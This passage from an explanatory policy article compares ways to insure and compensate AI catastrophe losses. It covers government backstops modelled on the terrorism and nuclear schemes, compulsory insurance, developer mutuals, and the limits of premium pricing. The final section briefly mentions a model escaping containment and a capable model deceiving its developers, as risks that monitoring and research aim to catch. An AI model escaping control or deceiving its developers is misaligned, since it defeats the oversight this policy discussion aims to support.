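The government could also promise in advance to pay the largest losses. Congress made a similar promise for terrorism losses in 2002, after insurers hit by the September 11 attacks had excluded terrorism from many policies. Trout and colleagues say the lack of cover grounded airliners and stopped construction projects, because contracts and bank loans required insurance that nobody would sell. They fear that insurers would stop covering AI just as suddenly after a disaster. Weil says Congress could set a cap to suit AI, as it did with the $100 billion annual cap for terrorism.

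CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered backstop based on the nuclear industry's Price-Anderson Act and introduce it in stages. It acknowledges that the Act covers about a hundred reactors at known sites under one regulator. An AI model, by contrast, can run anywhere and may affect thousands of businesses.

A backstop could weaken or strengthen the incentive to take care, depending on who pays before the government does. Suppose the law limited developers' liability, as in the nuclear scheme. An insurer would pay the first $2 billion of losses from the blackout, five developers would share the next $18 billion equally, and the government would pay $30 billion. The responsible developer would lose only $3.6 billion of its own money instead of $20 billion. The precaution would save it $28 million a year, much less than without the scheme.

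Now suppose the developer had to spend its own $20 billion before the government paid anything. The insurer would again pay $2 billion, and the government would pay $28 billion. If the government's fee to the developer equaled its expected loss, and it lowered the fee when the developer took the precaution, the precaution would save the developer $250 million a year, enough to make it worth buying.

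The federal terrorism programme charges no such fee in advance. Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. They still favour a backstop for AI because they think the government would probably rescue victims and important companies after a catastrophe anyway. If the government promised that help beforehand, it could at least demand fees, security measures and openness in return. It could also run classified tests of models and give insurers summary scores that no private evaluator could produce.

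This reply is convincing only if the government charges the fee. Developers would lobby to reduce it and could easily persuade politicians, since the cost of charging too little would probably fall on a later government.

### The proposals compared

The table assumes that a court holds the developer liable for the full $50 billion and that insurers, investors and the government can see whether the developer takes the $200 million precaution. In practice they would see only part of what the developer does, so most of the savings would be smaller.

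| Arrangement | Who pays, in order | Left unpaid | What the precaution saves the developer each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $300 million policy | Insurer $0.3 billion; developer $20 billion | $29.7 billion | About $100 million |
| Narrow mandate with a mutual | Mutual $2 billion; developer $20 billion | $28 billion | $110 million |
| Compulsory insurance of $10 billion | Insurer $10 billion; developer $20 billion | $20 billion | $150 million |
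| Catastrophe bonds | Investors $0.5 billion; developer $20 billion | $29.5 billion | Up to $104 million |
| Shared residual liability | Developer $20 billion; rivals $30 billion | Nothing, if the rivals can pay | $100 million, and $150 million for its rivals |
| Backstop with limited liability | Insurer $2 billion; five developers $18 billion; government $30 billion | Nothing | $28 million |
| Backstop with a risk-based fee | Insurer $2 billion; developer $20 billion; government $28 billion | Nothing | $250 million |

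The proposals can also be combined. Friedman would let his scheme cover losses above the limits of insurance, and Weil supports both shared liability and a public backstop for losses above the insurable amount.

### Prices based on guesswork

Critics object that nobody knows the chance of an AI catastrophe, so any premium would be a guess. Weil replies that an insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to sell cover. Insurers covered satellites before insurers had records of failed launches, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down.

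Those examples show that insurers will take on new risks, but not that they will take on large ones. In 1957 private insurers offered only $60 million of nuclear cover. A guessed price can also be far too high or far too low. A premium of 10 per cent of the limit would be fair if the insurer expected a full payout every ten years, which is ten times the risk in the blackout example.

Trout looked at how insurers had priced cyber attacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. He found that they priced known dangers fairly well, even when the odds were uncertain, but did very badly with dangers they had not considered, such as terrorism before 2001 and business closures during the Covid-19 pandemic. He would therefore require AI insurers to search systematically for new threats.

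He also argues that even crude premiums would help. An insurer that can't tell a careful developer from a careless one can still charge more to cover a model that more people use. This would discourage developers from releasing dangerous models widely, although it wouldn't encourage them to make the models safer. It would still be useful if competition is pushing developers to release models too soon.

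### A requirement nobody can meet

A law that required $10 billion of insurance would amount to a ban if no one sold it. Weil thinks that if a developer can't afford the premium for what it wants to do, the system is working. This makes sense when an insurer has studied the developer and found it dangerous, but much less sense when insurers refuse everyone because they don't understand the technology.

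Trout takes the problem more seriously and says that halting AI development for lack of insurance would be a "pyrrhic victory". The mutual and the joint underwriting association he proposes are meant to ensure that developers have someone to buy cover from. Lawmakers could also delay the insurance requirement until one of the two was open, and raise the required amount of cover in steps. They would need to require the mutual to accept new members on fair terms, or existing developers could keep out a competitor by refusing to insure it.

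### Insurers in place of regulators

Another worry is that a government that leaves the checking to insurers would never build up its own expertise. CSIS favours a larger role for insurers but acknowledges that they are not democratically accountable and need not consider public interests that do not affect their own losses.

Trout agrees that the danger is real but thinks private and public rules can support each other. Some insurers have developed a safety measure and then lobbied the government to require it, as with airbags. Private rules may also work better when companies believe the government will step in if they fail.

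He identifies a problem that especially affects his own mutual. In negligence cases, courts tend to judge a company's care by its industry's normal practice. An insurer covering the whole industry could therefore save money by keeping normal practice undemanding, since each improvement would raise the standard that all its customers had to meet. Strict liability would remove that incentive, because the insurer would pay for the harm regardless of normal practice. This is a good reason to pass something like the Future of Life Institute's bill before creating a mutual, and to let a regulator set standards that the mutual can't lower.

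### Losses no fund could compensate

Some AI risks are far larger than the blackout. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and Weil accepts that no private fund could pay for a disaster on that scale. If a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue or compensate, so a developer would have no additional payment to fear from that risk.

Weil answers that many precautions work against both large and small disasters. Better protection against theft, stronger containment during tests and closer monitoring of agents would have helped in the Hugging Face break-in, and would also help against a model that escaped and did far worse. An insurer that required these precautions to avoid ordinary claims would also reduce the risk of extinction.

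The precautions that limit an insurer's losses probably overlap only partly with those that prevent the worst accidents. An insurer with a $2 billion limit loses the same amount in a $2 billion accident as in human extinction, so it has no financial reason to pay for a precaution that helps only in the worst cases. For example, it might insist on better access controls but see little value in years of research into whether a much more capable model would deceive its developers. To guard against the worst cases, a regulator would need the power to stop a release without waiting for an insurer to object.
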